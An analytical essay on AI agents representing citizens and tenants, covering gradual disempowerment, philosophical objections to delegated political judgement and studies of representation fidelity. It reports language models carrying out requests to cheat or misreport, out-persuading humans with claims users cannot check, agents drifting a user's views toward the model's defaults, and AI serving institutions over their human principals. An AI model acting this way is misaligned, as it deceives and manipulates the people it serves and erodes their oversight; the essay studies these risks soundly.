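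His other reason is coordination. Suppose a company owns 5,000 flats and its agents are no cleverer than the tenants'. The company's agents share one goal and can share information. When one tenant refuses an increase, they all learn of it at once and can all take the same position the next day. The tenants' agents act for 5,000 different people. One tenant wants a new boiler, another plans to leave in the spring, and most have told their agents to keep their maximum rent secret.

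A reader of Kulveit's post replied that representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, provided they had shared values. That condition is hard to meet. Agents make it easier for the tenants to talk, but part of the tenants' difficulty is that they want different things, which is less of a problem for the company. Still, the tenants need not agree on everything. If their agents can get 4,000 of them to refuse anything above 4 per cent, the company has a serious problem, and organising that without agents would take months.

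Another reader asked why companies would do things disastrous for their own shareholders, who are people too. In his reply to the notes, Kulveit suggests that a company's agents will serve the company rather than the humans nominally in charge of it, and he says the same of governments. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, ministers end up approving decisions they no longer shape. If the systems instead serve one person, such as a president, the country moves toward personal rule.

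### A state that empowers its citizens

Kulveit concludes that representatives need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens, but he doesn't propose a design for one. Caputo gives law a similar role and expects it to become a key means of protecting commitments to human participation from pressure to replace people.

But the state is one of the institutions that may stop needing its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues recognise. If people lose their wages and the government supports them from taxes on AI, they lose economic influence over the government, and the government gains influence over them. A pensioner who depends on a monthly payment may hesitate to join a protest against the ministry that sends it.

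Representatives might reduce this danger. The notes suggest that many problems of overseeing an automated government might disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. One person can't check 10,000 automated benefit decisions, but the agents of the people affected could compare cases and find a pattern. The agents would need a legal right to see the decisions, and citizens would have to win that right while the government still needed their support.

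### People with nothing to bargain with

A commenter on Greenblatt's post asks what a representative could do for a labourer whose job robots now do better, and who has no savings and no skill that anybody needs. Even a brilliant agent would have nothing to offer on his behalf. The commenter asks sarcastically whether the agents will organise a march on the data centres.

One answer is that the labourer still has a vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that the remedies for disempowerment will be largely political, because humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Votes may protect the labourer better than investment would. By investing, a group with 1 per cent of a country's wealth can at best keep that share, but people who live mainly from their work are a majority in most countries and could outvote the owners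 of capital.

This works only while votes affect what governments do, and Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while their results matter less. A vote is therefore most valuable now, when governments still need people's work and taxes. An agent could help most by getting its principal to use that vote soon to obtain something lasting, such as a share in a public fund or a legal right. Greenblatt likewise wants people to negotiate while they still have power. *Position* argues for an AI tax, which parliaments would also have to pass before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

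The same commenter thinks that good representatives will necessarily come too late. While AI is limited, the results depend on the user's skill and attention, and large firms employ skilled people full time. Once AI is so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, it is also good enough to replace most workers. This argument is powerful, but the change need not be so abrupt. An agent doesn't have to beat a company's legal department to tell Joan that a bill before parliament would abolish her right to appeal, and a million people who learn this in time can put pressure on their elected representatives. They would still be at a disadvantage, though probably a smaller one than without the agents.

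### Who supplies the agents

People without an income can't pay for powerful agents, so somebody else has to train and run them. The commenter expects that supplier to become a target, because representatives for everyone would be the greatest threat to powerful people, who would all want to dismantle the system or take it over. A government might make the reasonable-sounding demand that every agent obey the law first and its principal second, but it could then control the agents by rewriting the law.

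A reader of Kulveit's post proposes a system that would make such a takeover easier. To stop the rich from buying better agents, the government would run an equally powerful one for each citizen. The agents would debate under fixed rules in a parliament the size of the population, and the state would ban competing private agents. This would remove the inequality that worries Kulveit, but everyone would depend on the government for their agent.

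Another commenter on Greenblatt's post replies that the powerful are divided. Donald Trump and his allies in Silicon Valley were unwelcome in many circles only a few years before they gained so much influence. Even in office, they need support from groups that want different things. If several such groups have strong models, some will try to corrupt a system of public agents and others will defend it, though the commenter accepts that the corruption may still succeed.

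This is a good reply to the claim that everyone in power would unite against the agents, but it is weaker evidence that the public would benefit from the divisions. Employers who compete fiercely may still all want lower wages. A politician has much less reason to defend the labourer's agent if she doesn't need the labourer's vote.

### Agents that win by not asking

Greenblatt wants representatives that are both aligned and competitive, but these aims can conflict, since someone who checks every decision slows her agent down. A reader of Kulveit's post fears that people who start out powerful and let their agents act recklessly will be the ones who pull ahead.

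*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. The study adds that if these teams' work is cheaper or better, it will displace work that people do alone, even if it no longer reflects human values.

The notes on gradual disempowerment offer a partial answer. Joan could let her agent make as much money as possible without consulting her, and then spend the money on whatever she values. As long as the agent stays within the law and the limits she sets, she loses little by not approving each trade. But when her agent speaks for her on the tenants' committee, its job is to express her views accurately. If it wins the argument by abandoning her position, it has failed her, even if it gets her a lower rent. Competition is therefore a greater threat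 to political representatives than to investment agents.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are empirical. For example, researchers can have models bargain with each other to test whether a stronger agent gets a better deal, and how much better. Kulveit's group began such experiments but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money.

The claim that governments will neglect people they no longer tax can also be tested, although only slowly. Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If taxes on AI companies and their customers push other countries' shares towards those levels, Drago and Laine will take it as a sign that the curse has begun. Norway's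 generous welfare state suggests that a government's treatment of its citizens can't be judged from that share alone.

Kulveit and colleagues would track other signs, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would help with the question of timing, particularly alongside a comparison of the agents available to the public with those AI companies keep for themselves.

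Kulveit expects people to lose influence quietly, and gives the British monarchy as an example of power that faded while its forms remained. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. A commenter objected that the monarchy did not lose its power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. If ordinary people's power disappears through similar open conflict, they will see it coming and won't need an agent to warn them, although they may need one to help them organise. Greenblatt's warnings would be most useful if the loss is quiet.

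Evidence can't settle how much losing influence would matter to someone who remained comfortable. One reader of Kulveit's post thinks people could do well without power if AI systems truly cared about them, as pets do with good owners, but doubts it will happen. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be enormous even if people remained comfortable, because they could no longer direct the economy towards ends they had chosen. Kulveit separately worries about AI changing what people want.

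## The case against delegating political judgement

Suppose Joan's agent does everything its supporters hope for. It knows her views, keeps to its mandate and argues as well as the landlord's agent. Some critics would still want Joan to attend the tenants' meeting herself, because they think people learn to make political judgements by making them, or that nobody can make one for somebody else. Others doubt that the views Joan gives her agent would remain her own for long.

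### Learning by taking part

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill complained that most jobs are routines that never lead people to think beyond themselves and their families. Jury service and parish office, he argued, make people weigh interests other than their own and apply principles that serve the general good, usually beside others with more practice at it. Mill called this a "school of public spirit" and thought that without it, people see a neighbour only as a rival.

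The tenants' committee is a small school of this kind. If Joan were there when the committee discussed the two pensioners, she would have to decide what she owed them. If her agent attends instead, it may predict her answer correctly, but she will come home from sea knowing no more about the pensioners than when she left.

Mill also imagined a perfect despot, a man of superhuman energy who runs everything for "a mentally passive people", and asked what sort of human beings could develop under him. His subjects would lose the habit of thinking about public business even if they approved of all his decisions. Joan is freer than they are, because she can overrule her agent and they cannot legally disobey the despot, but people with excellent agents might lose the habit too.

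The political theorist Carole Pateman extended the argument to the workplace. She argued that people who help to run their factory or office gain skills and confidence that they then use in politics. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, tested this with a survey that followed a representative sample of Swedes over time, and found no effect on political participation. He suspects that earlier studies overestimated the effect because they compared different people at a single moment, which makes it hard to tell whether committee work makes people politically active or active people join committees. Adman's result weakens Pateman's claim, though Mill cared more about how citizens think than about how often they take part, and a survey of participation doesn't measure that.

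Mill himself answers much of this objection. He accepted that nobody in a state larger than a small town can take part in more than a fraction of public business, and he asked only that each citizen take part "at least occasionally". A woman who leaves forty minor consultations to her agent and serves on a jury would meet that standard, and she may even have more time for the jury. The danger is that she gets so used to sending the agent that she comes to resent being called for jury service.

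### Will and stewardship

Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have rejected Mill's compromise. In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that a law declares the general will, meaning roughly what citizens want for their common good, and that nobody can represent a will because it is "either the same, or other; there is no intermediate possibility". He concludes that deputies are only the people's stewards and can settle nothing finally, and that a law the people have not ratified in person is void. He says the English are free only while they are electing a parliament.

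An agent that correctly predicts 95 of Joan's 100 votes is very good if fidelity is measured as a percentage. Rousseau would consider the score irrelevant, because he saw voting as something a citizen does, and Joan does nothing when software works out what she would have chosen. He would also object to instructing the agent to look after Joan's interests. It would then report what she wants for herself, and combining 10,000 such reports doesn't produce a view about the common good.

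Rousseau's argument, however, rules out every parliament as well as every agent, and he concedes that his alternative could work only in a very small city. He also allows people to delegate carrying out laws, though not making them. On that view, residents could vote in person to replace their boilers and then send agents to bargain with the suppliers. Helm-Burger's agents, which draft compromises for constituents to vote on, are also close to stewards.

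Rousseau admits that the Greeks had time for their assemblies partly because slaves did their work. A defender of AI agents could argue that software would give citizens some of the same leisure, without enslaving anybody, if it handled chores such as phone contracts and rent disputes. But this argument supports delegating chores so that people have time to vote for themselves.

### Changing minds in an empty room

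The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether the people it affects could accept it after a free discussion in which only the better argument carries weight. Such a discussion requires participants who might change their minds. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, turned a similar idea into a method called the deliberative poll. Organisers question a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and put questions to experts, and then repeat the original questions to see whether their answers have changed.

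Burke's objection covers an agent that sticks to Joan's instructions whatever the other tenants say. But an agent that gives way wouldn't satisfy Habermas either, because it changes its position in her name while she still holds the old one. She then faces a rent increase whose justification she never heard, and may have to defend it to a neighbour who asks why she voted for it. Early evidence fits this worry, since people whose agents deliberated for them changed their own views less than people who took part themselves. If all the tenants send agents, none of them hears the argument.

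But a deliberative poll leaves a similar gap. A few hundred participants may change their minds while millions of other people hear none of the discussion, and the results are still useful as advice. Agents could narrow the gap by sending each absent tenant a report of the arguments that influenced the discussion. This helps only if she reads it before the decision binds her. She can catch up later on an advisory discussion, but for the rent increase, the committee would have to give absent members a few days to confirm or withdraw their votes, which is slower but feasible.

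### How an agent can shape the views it reports

These objections all assume Joan has views of her own, which her agent represents well or badly. Kulveit thinks nearly all economic remedies for gradual disempowerment ignore where people's preferences come from. People get them partly from parents, friends, newspapers and films. If AI systems write more of the news and provide more of people's companionship, they will have more influence over what people want. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms with a financial interest in replacing workers can use their growing wealth to shape public opinion as well as policy.

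A representative gives this influence a direct route into politics. When Joan's agent asks what she wants on the rent cap, its choice of questions affects her answer. Where she has said nothing, it uses its model's default. Before the next discussion, it sends her a briefing, choosing which facts to include and in what order. She reads it and moves slightly towards the position it describes. The agent then asks again, records the new answer as hers and argues for it in public. Other tenants' agents summarise that argument for their owners, so Joan may soon hear it from a neighbour as well.

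Small shifts in a person's views can add up. Suppose Joan wants a 3 per cent cap and the model's default is 6 per cent. As in the example from Chen and colleagues, she has told her agent enough to bring it two thirds of the way from the default to her view, so it argues for 4 per cent. Suppose also that each weekly briefing moves her a tenth of the way towards her agent's position, and that she keeps the agent equally well informed as her view changes. She would want 3.1 per cent after one week and about 5.5 per cent after a year, when her agent would argue for about 5.7 per cent.

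The gap between Joan and the agent has shrunk from 1 point to less than 0.2. A test that compared the agent's statements with Joan's own answers would therefore show a big improvement in fidelity, but only because her views have moved toward the agent's. The agent is no better at identifying her views, and she has no reason to correct it because it says what she now thinks.

Defenders can reply that everybody's views are shaped by outside influences. If Joan moves to 5 per cent because her agent showed her a sound report on repairs, she has learned something, and Fishkin's method is designed to produce changes of that kind. That is true, but Joan's agent both briefs her and votes for her, whereas after reading a newspaper she still casts the vote herself. Newspapers also offer a range of views, while if millions of agents run on a handful of models, their owners may all drift towards the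 same few defaults.

### What one conversation can do

The tenth in that example is a guess. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strong the real influence could be. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants each rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model trying to change their minds, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a model.

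Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans. An agent that asked Joan's opinion straight after such a conversation would quite often record the opposite of what she had thought that morning.

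The advantage appears to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Joan's feeling of being better informed is therefore poor evidence that she is.

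The models' lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among the better informed). That gives Mill some support, because citizens who stop following politics may become easier for their agents to persuade.

When 2,782 participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. If AI's effect faded at a steady rate over ten months, it lost about 4.5 per cent a week. With that much fading in the earlier example, Joan's drift would level off at about 4.3 per cent instead of continuing towards 6, and would stay there for as long as the briefings continued. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, which might reinforce each other or bore people.

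These figures probably overstate what a well-meaning agent would do by accident, since the researchers instructed the models to persuade. They are better evidence of what a provider could achieve on purpose. But the models were talking to strangers, while Joan's agent knows about her savings, her boiler and her plans for the spring. It is unclear how much more persuasive this knowledge would make it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology persuade significantly better, while another found only small effects from personalisation.

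### Setting a goal and looking away

Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments, several of which used a die. Participants saw ten rolls and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Of those who reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest.

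Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

| How the participant gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95 per cent |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75 per cent |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50 per cent |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15 per cent |

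The results were nearly the same in a study where researchers assigned 597 people to delegate or not and in one where 801 people could choose. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people don't have to ask for it explicitly.

People are likely to give a negotiating agent instructions of this kind. "Get me the lowest rent you can" sets a goal and leaves the method open. Ruth, the homeowner who would lose 12 from the new flats and gains by claiming 16, would never have to type the false number, because she could tell her agent to get a good price and not ask how it did so.

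The comparison with the dial is imperfect, because people would instruct a representative in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues tested written instructions, only about a quarter requested cheating, and in the die game people requested no more cheating from machines than from human agents. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in a game about declaring income for tax. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an explicit ban at the end of the instructions stopped most of the cheating. Still, a solicitor who refuses to lie about a boiler gives the landlord some protection that an obedient agent would not.

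Voting is less exposed to this problem than bargaining, since a vote states a preference, not a fact like a die roll that an agent could misreport. But an agent can invent hardship in the discussion before a vote as easily as in a negotiation. Choosing agents carefully may not prevent this. In a further experiment, participants who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred the dishonest agents. Mansbridge's selection model relies on people choosing agents who share their aims, and some people want to benefit from dishonesty without being held responsible.

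Some evidence favours delegation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who delegated became more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The paper also cites an older experiment in which people who had to choose a human agent to divide money tended to pick whoever would give the least away. The temptation to delegate selfish choices therefore predates AI, and its effect seems to depend on the game.

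### When people hand over their judgement

Experiments show what people might do with agents, while *Who's in Charge?* examines what they already do with a chatbot. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. They searched for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to express their values.

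Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort a person's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate and severe cases together made up about 5 per cent of conversations on society and culture, the category closest to politics, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development. These figures measure the potential for harm in single conversations. They don't measure how many people were worse off or what happened to them later.

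People's ratings are more troubling for anyone who relies on users to correct their agents. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave the flagged ones a thumbs-up more often than average, even where they had evidently adopted a false belief. The ratings were much lower where someone had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and then regretted it. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me". People seem much better at recognising words that aren't theirs than at noticing that their beliefs have changed. Joan would probably object if her agent voted for 6 per cent while she still wanted 3, but she would be less likely to object if it had spent a year persuading her that 6 was right.

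*Who's in Charge?* does not treat delegation as harmful in itself. In one of its examples, a person who is short of time has an AI draft her public comment on a plan to clear a forest, which disempowers her only if the comment misstates her position. The study treats lost skills the same way. A sailor who has GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars without losing any control over her life. The loss matters when someone needs the skill to see her situation accurately, judge it or act on her values. Political judgement is surely such a skill. Joan loses little if she forgets how to lay out a letter to the council, but if she can no longer tell a fair offer from a poor one, she can't supervise the agent that negotiates for her.

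None of these studies followed people for long enough to see such a loss. The coached debaters' results hint weakly at a gain instead. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they used 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, although they did not become significantly more persuasive. But they were still doing their own arguing, and someone who sends an agent gets none of that practice.

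### People who have no voice now

Many of these objections apply to politicians too. A voter who chooses a member of parliament every few years delegates thousands of decisions to someone who has probably never met her and usually votes with the party. She learns little from the member's votes and can't undo them. *Who's in Charge?* notes that members of the House of Commons already appear to use AI to help write their speeches, so AI may play a part in representing a citizen even if she has no agent.

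For many people, the alternative to an imperfect agent is having no say at all. When Mill wrote, Britain's working classes had no direct part in government. He believed that most members of parliament sincerely wished them well, but that hardly any ever looked at a strike through a working man's eyes. When a group has nobody present to defend it, others overlook its interests without meaning any harm. A nurse on night shifts is in a similar position when the council discusses bus routes. If her agent gets the council to notice that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, it has helped her, even if it describes the rest of her views badly.

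The reply is limited by Mill's view, in the same passage, that nobody's good intentions make it safe for people to tie their own hands, so the nurse must keep the right to attend and speak. How much politics would lose or gain depends on who uses agents. Little participation is lost if they mostly speak for people who would otherwise stay away. But if committee members like Joan's neighbours also stop coming, the town loses people who were learning to govern it. Nobody yet knows which group would be larger.

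The defenders' best point may be that people can correct or dismiss an agent at any time. Joan can overrule hers tonight, while a voter may have to wait five years to replace a representative. People had no such power over Mill's despot or Rousseau's deputies. But few people have used it so far, as Habermolt's eight revisions among 91 users suggest, and a person whose views have drifted along with her agent's will see no reason to correct it.

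### Making correction work

A dated record would help. The agent could ask for Joan's opinion before briefing her, and save the answer in her own words where the agent couldn't alter it. At the end of the year, she could see that she had gone from 3 per cent to 5.5. She might be happy with the change, but she could at least ask which arguments had moved her and check whether they were true.

Joan still couldn't tell whether she had drifted or learned, but researchers could find out by comparing groups. A service with 10,000 willing users could choose 1,000 at random and send them no briefings on rent caps for six months. If the other 9,000 moved towards the model's default and the 1,000 didn't, the briefings would probably be the cause. The service could then try shorter briefings, since limiting AI to human length and speed in the persuasion experiments cut its effect from about 14 points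 to about 10.

Dishonesty needs a different remedy. Köbis and colleagues want designers to avoid interfaces that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and to always let people choose not to delegate. In both of their experiments with written instructions, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Joan's agent could ask her to confirm each factual claim it plans to make about her, such as that her heating failed twice last winter, so that she could not lie without knowing it.

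All this takes time, so one compromise is to check only a few decisions properly. Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent that makes 200 decisions a year for them. Each agent could pick five of those decisions at random and ask its user what she wants before acting, without revealing its own guess. We would learn little about Joan's agent from her five answers, but all 5,000 would show how often agents like hers get things wrong, and on which subjects. If Joan didn't reply, her agent would abstain. If she did, she would spend a few minutes making up her own mind about a bus route or a pensioner's rent.

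## Whether an agent can speak accurately for a person

Comparing an agent's decisions with its principal's own answers shows how often the agent misrepresents her, but only once someone has decided what counts as an error. Suppose Joan would have told the tenants' committee that a 6 per cent rent increase was daylight robbery with a broken boiler. Her agent says that she objects to the 6 per cent increase because the landlord hasn't repaired the heating. The committee would probably respond the same way to both statements, even though the wording is very different.

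### Matching her words or matching the result

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define both kinds of accuracy. A clone says whatever the person would have said, with the same probability, in every situation that could arise. If π* describes how the people themselves would behave, and π̃ how the group behaves with agents in some of their places, a clone satisfies

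π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x)

for every situation x and every possible remark u. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because many differences in style have no effect on what the group decides. Checking remarks one at a time can also be too lenient. An agent that is slightly off in each remark may take the discussion further off course every round, as the others respond to it.

What they call a representative only has to leave the result as good for the participants, on average, as it would have been with the people there. They measure how far an agent falls short by

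gap = max L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here τ is the procedure for reaching a decision, ω is the outcome, Q scores the outcome for each participant, and L measures the difference between the two sets of average scores. The maximum is over all the procedures and scorings under consideration, so the gap measures the agent's worst case. It is zero for a perfect representative.

Whether an agent passes the test depends heavily on the choice of procedures. Suppose five tenants each name the highest increase they would accept, and the committee offers the landlord the middle figure. Joan would say 4 per cent, and the others say 3, 3, 3 and 6. The middle figure is 3 whatever Joan's agent says, so an agent that says 6 passes. If the committee offers the average instead, Joan's answer gives 3.8 per cent and the agent's gives 4.2, so the agent fails. An agent tested on a single procedure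 can therefore be badly wrong about its principal without anyone noticing.

### Replacing people in British discussions

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five through the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. The agents replaced participants only in writing critiques of the mediator's draft statement, which the mediator then revised. The researchers trained the agents on data from 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462, using questions that were also absent from the training data.

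One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model wrote a critique that agreed with the draft and repeated this fear. The smaller one left the fear out, writing only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well.

When trained agents replaced one member's critique, or the whole group's, the final statements scored about as well as the originals. Untrained models did clearly worse. This is encouraging, but the participants weren't asked to rate the statements, and the scores came from another model that predicts how much each person would agree. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test.

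The mediator also tends to ignore a critique that differs from the rest. A separate AI judge compared the final statements with the originals. When the weakest agent's critique replaced one person's, the score was only 13 per cent below the best achievable, against 30 per cent when such agents replaced everybody. Replacing one person is therefore an easy test, much like Joan's committee when it uses the middle figure. The models are also old, but better ones would not remove either weakness in the measurement.

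The experiment is more informative about what an agent should know. Models given a person's writing on other questions predicted her critiques much better than models given only her demographic details, such as age, region, income and party. Adding the demographic details to her writing made little difference. This favours agents that interview the people they represent over agents that work from a profile, as the landlord's model of Joan does. Jarrett and colleagues nevertheless want to use such agents to test decision procedures in simulation, and do not recommend them as substitutes for accountable people.

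### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

When a whole town votes through agents, the direction of their errors can matter more than the number. Say 55 per cent of residents favour a rent cap, and each agent has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the opposite of what its principal thinks. The expected vote in favour is

0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.53

or 53 per cent. Most of the mistakes about supporters cancel against mistakes about opponents, and the cap still passes.

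Now suppose the agents are always right about opponents but misreport one supporter in ten as an opponent. Perhaps some supporters add that small landlords will need help, and their agents take this as a no. Support falls to

0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495

or 49.5 per cent, and the cap fails. Only 5.5 per cent of the agents were wrong this time, compared with 20 per cent before. A provider that advertised 94.5 per cent accuracy would be telling the truth, and its agents would still have reversed the town's decision.

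Random errors cancel reliably only in large groups. If a committee of 11 is split six to five and every member sends an agent with a 20 per cent chance of error, the committee reaches the wrong decision about 40 per cent of the time. Even when a town of 10,000 gets the right result, about 2,000 people have had an agent vote against their wishes. Rousseau would object to that, though somebody who sees voting only as a way to reach good decisions may not.

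### Predicting Brazilian voters

Real agents' errors are unlikely to be completely random. The Brazilian data that Gudiño-Rosero uses make it possible to examine these errors, because they include 8,719 choices that the 267 volunteers made between pairs of proposals. He fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from a few personal details, such as age, education, location and political orientation.

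| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 76.7 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.4 per cent |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 per cent |
| Falcon 7B | 69.3 per cent |
| BERT, an older and simpler model | 50.8 per cent |

The best model did well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it was still wrong almost a quarter of the time. The "bundle rule", a harder comparison, assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants considering Lula's proposals, the rule is right about 71 per cent of the time, whereas all six language models reached at least 80 per cent and the best beat the rule by 15 points.

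The language models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 combinations of voter, candidate and model. They could also choose between two proposals from the same programme, which the rule cannot do, and were right 65 to 77 per cent of the time. So the models had learned something beyond party loyalty.

They had learned more about some people than others. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. Uneven accuracy of this kind can change a result. Suppose 48 per cent of a town support a rent cap, and agents are right about 80 per cent of supporters but only 70 per cent of opponents. They would report

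0.48 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.30 = 0.54

or 54 per cent in favour, so a proposal that most residents oppose would pass comfortably. If the agents were right about 75 per cent of people on each side, they would report 49 per cent and the proposal would correctly fail.

Some mistakes were unrelated to the voter. The models sometimes changed their answer when the two proposals swapped places, and in some cases they gave the same answer in both orders less than 70 per cent of the time. An agent can avoid this by answering the question in both orders and consulting the person it represents if the answers differ.

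The models predicted the preferences of the group better than those of individual members. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all participants. Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised this to about 75 per cent, evidently because many individual errors cancelled out. Accurate group predictions are useful to a pollster, but they don't help a voter whose choices the model got wrong.

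This part of Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis reprints a 2024 paper, so newer models might well do better. The test was also harder than the one a personal agent would face, because the models had never seen any choices by the people whose preferences they predicted. When he gave GPT-3.5 some of each person's earlier choices, the estimates for the group improved more than they had with demographic details alone. The British experiment supports the same conclusion. It is therefore reasonable to expect an agent that talks to its principal to do better.

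### From an interview to an opinion on Habermolt

Habermolt is the best example of how such an agent works with real users. The agent first talks with the user, under instructions to be natural, keep its messages short and ask one question at a time. Whenever the user reveals something about her values, the agent decides whether to save it in its memory, a free-text document that she can read and edit. The agent uses the same document in every discussion it joins.

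When the agent joins a discussion by itself, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory. The first sentence must state the user's position and the second her strongest reason. The instructions forbid the agent to hedge or present both sides. If her position is unclear from the memory, the agent should write that she has no clear position. If the user instead sends the agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews her about that topic.

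The agents propose statements for the group to adopt and rank them. The site then picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If the majorities run in a circle, as they did for Ann, Ben and Cara, the method compares how strong the majorities are.

The site has no rounds and usually no deadline. When somebody proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents judge it. The site also recalculates the winner whenever a user edits something her agent produced.

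For the weekly email, a language model compares the agent's recent actions with the memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This can catch an opinion that departs from the memory. But if the agent misunderstood the user in the interview and saved the mistake, an opinion that repeats it will look accurate because it matches the memory.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues couldn't measure directly whether the opinions were accurate, so they measured how similar the opinions were to one another. If agents replace information about their users with the underlying model's typical responses, they will produce similar opinions for people with different views. The study used cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts' meaning and is higher when the texts are more alike.

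| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity within a discussion | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| By itself, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By itself, on an outside system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions were more varied when the agent had asked its user about the topic. In the least varied discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without asking began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all these agents had a substantial memory to draw on. Opinions from agents on outside systems were no more varied, even though those agents presumably used a wider range of models. This suggests that the similarity reflects a general tendency of language models on such topics more than a peculiarity of the model Habermolt uses.

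A longer memory didn't help either. Agents with longer memories gave opinions that were slightly more similar to the others in the same discussion, with a correlation of 0.15. This doesn't prove that extra information is useless, because people who tell their agents a lot may resemble each other. But it is a reason not to judge an agent by how much it has on file. An agent with twenty pages about Joan's childhood and her taste in films would still have no information about her views on boilers.

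Low and colleagues accept that similarity is an imperfect measure of fidelity. People who agree should have similar opinions, and an agent that made up views at random would produce varied ones. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who asked for these interviews may have had more distinctive views or chosen more divisive topics. A better test would have agents write opinions for the same users on the same question before and after an interview, then ask each user which one she would sign. It is fairly likely that the topic interviews helped, but unclear by how much.

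### What users changed

Revisions are hard to use as a direct measure of error, because only 8 of 91 users have made any, and a revision doesn't show whether the user is correcting her agent or has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was.

The few explanations that users gave for their corrections show how agents misstated their views. Low and colleagues examined 15 of these explanations, about half of which followed an email drawing attention to a risky opinion. A common complaint was that the agent had overstated the user's view. One user changed a claim that AI is "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and "always" became "generally" elsewhere. Other corrections restored part of a view that the agent had left out. One agent reported support for keeping AI models proprietary for safety but omitted the user's wish for open models released after a delay.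 Another user couldn't understand the opinion her agent had written in her name because it was full of jargon.

The first two complaints may partly result from the ban on hedging. Low and colleagues introduced the ban to bring out people's real positions instead of a balanced summary, and it probably does. But for someone whose real position is "generally, with exceptions", the hedge is part of the opinion. If many agents remove these qualifications, the group will look more divided than it is, and compromises will be harder to find.

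Asking the agent to try again didn't always work. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point about the Soviet Union but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Users saved a new version in nine of the 12 exchanges that the explanations came from, and abandoned the other three.

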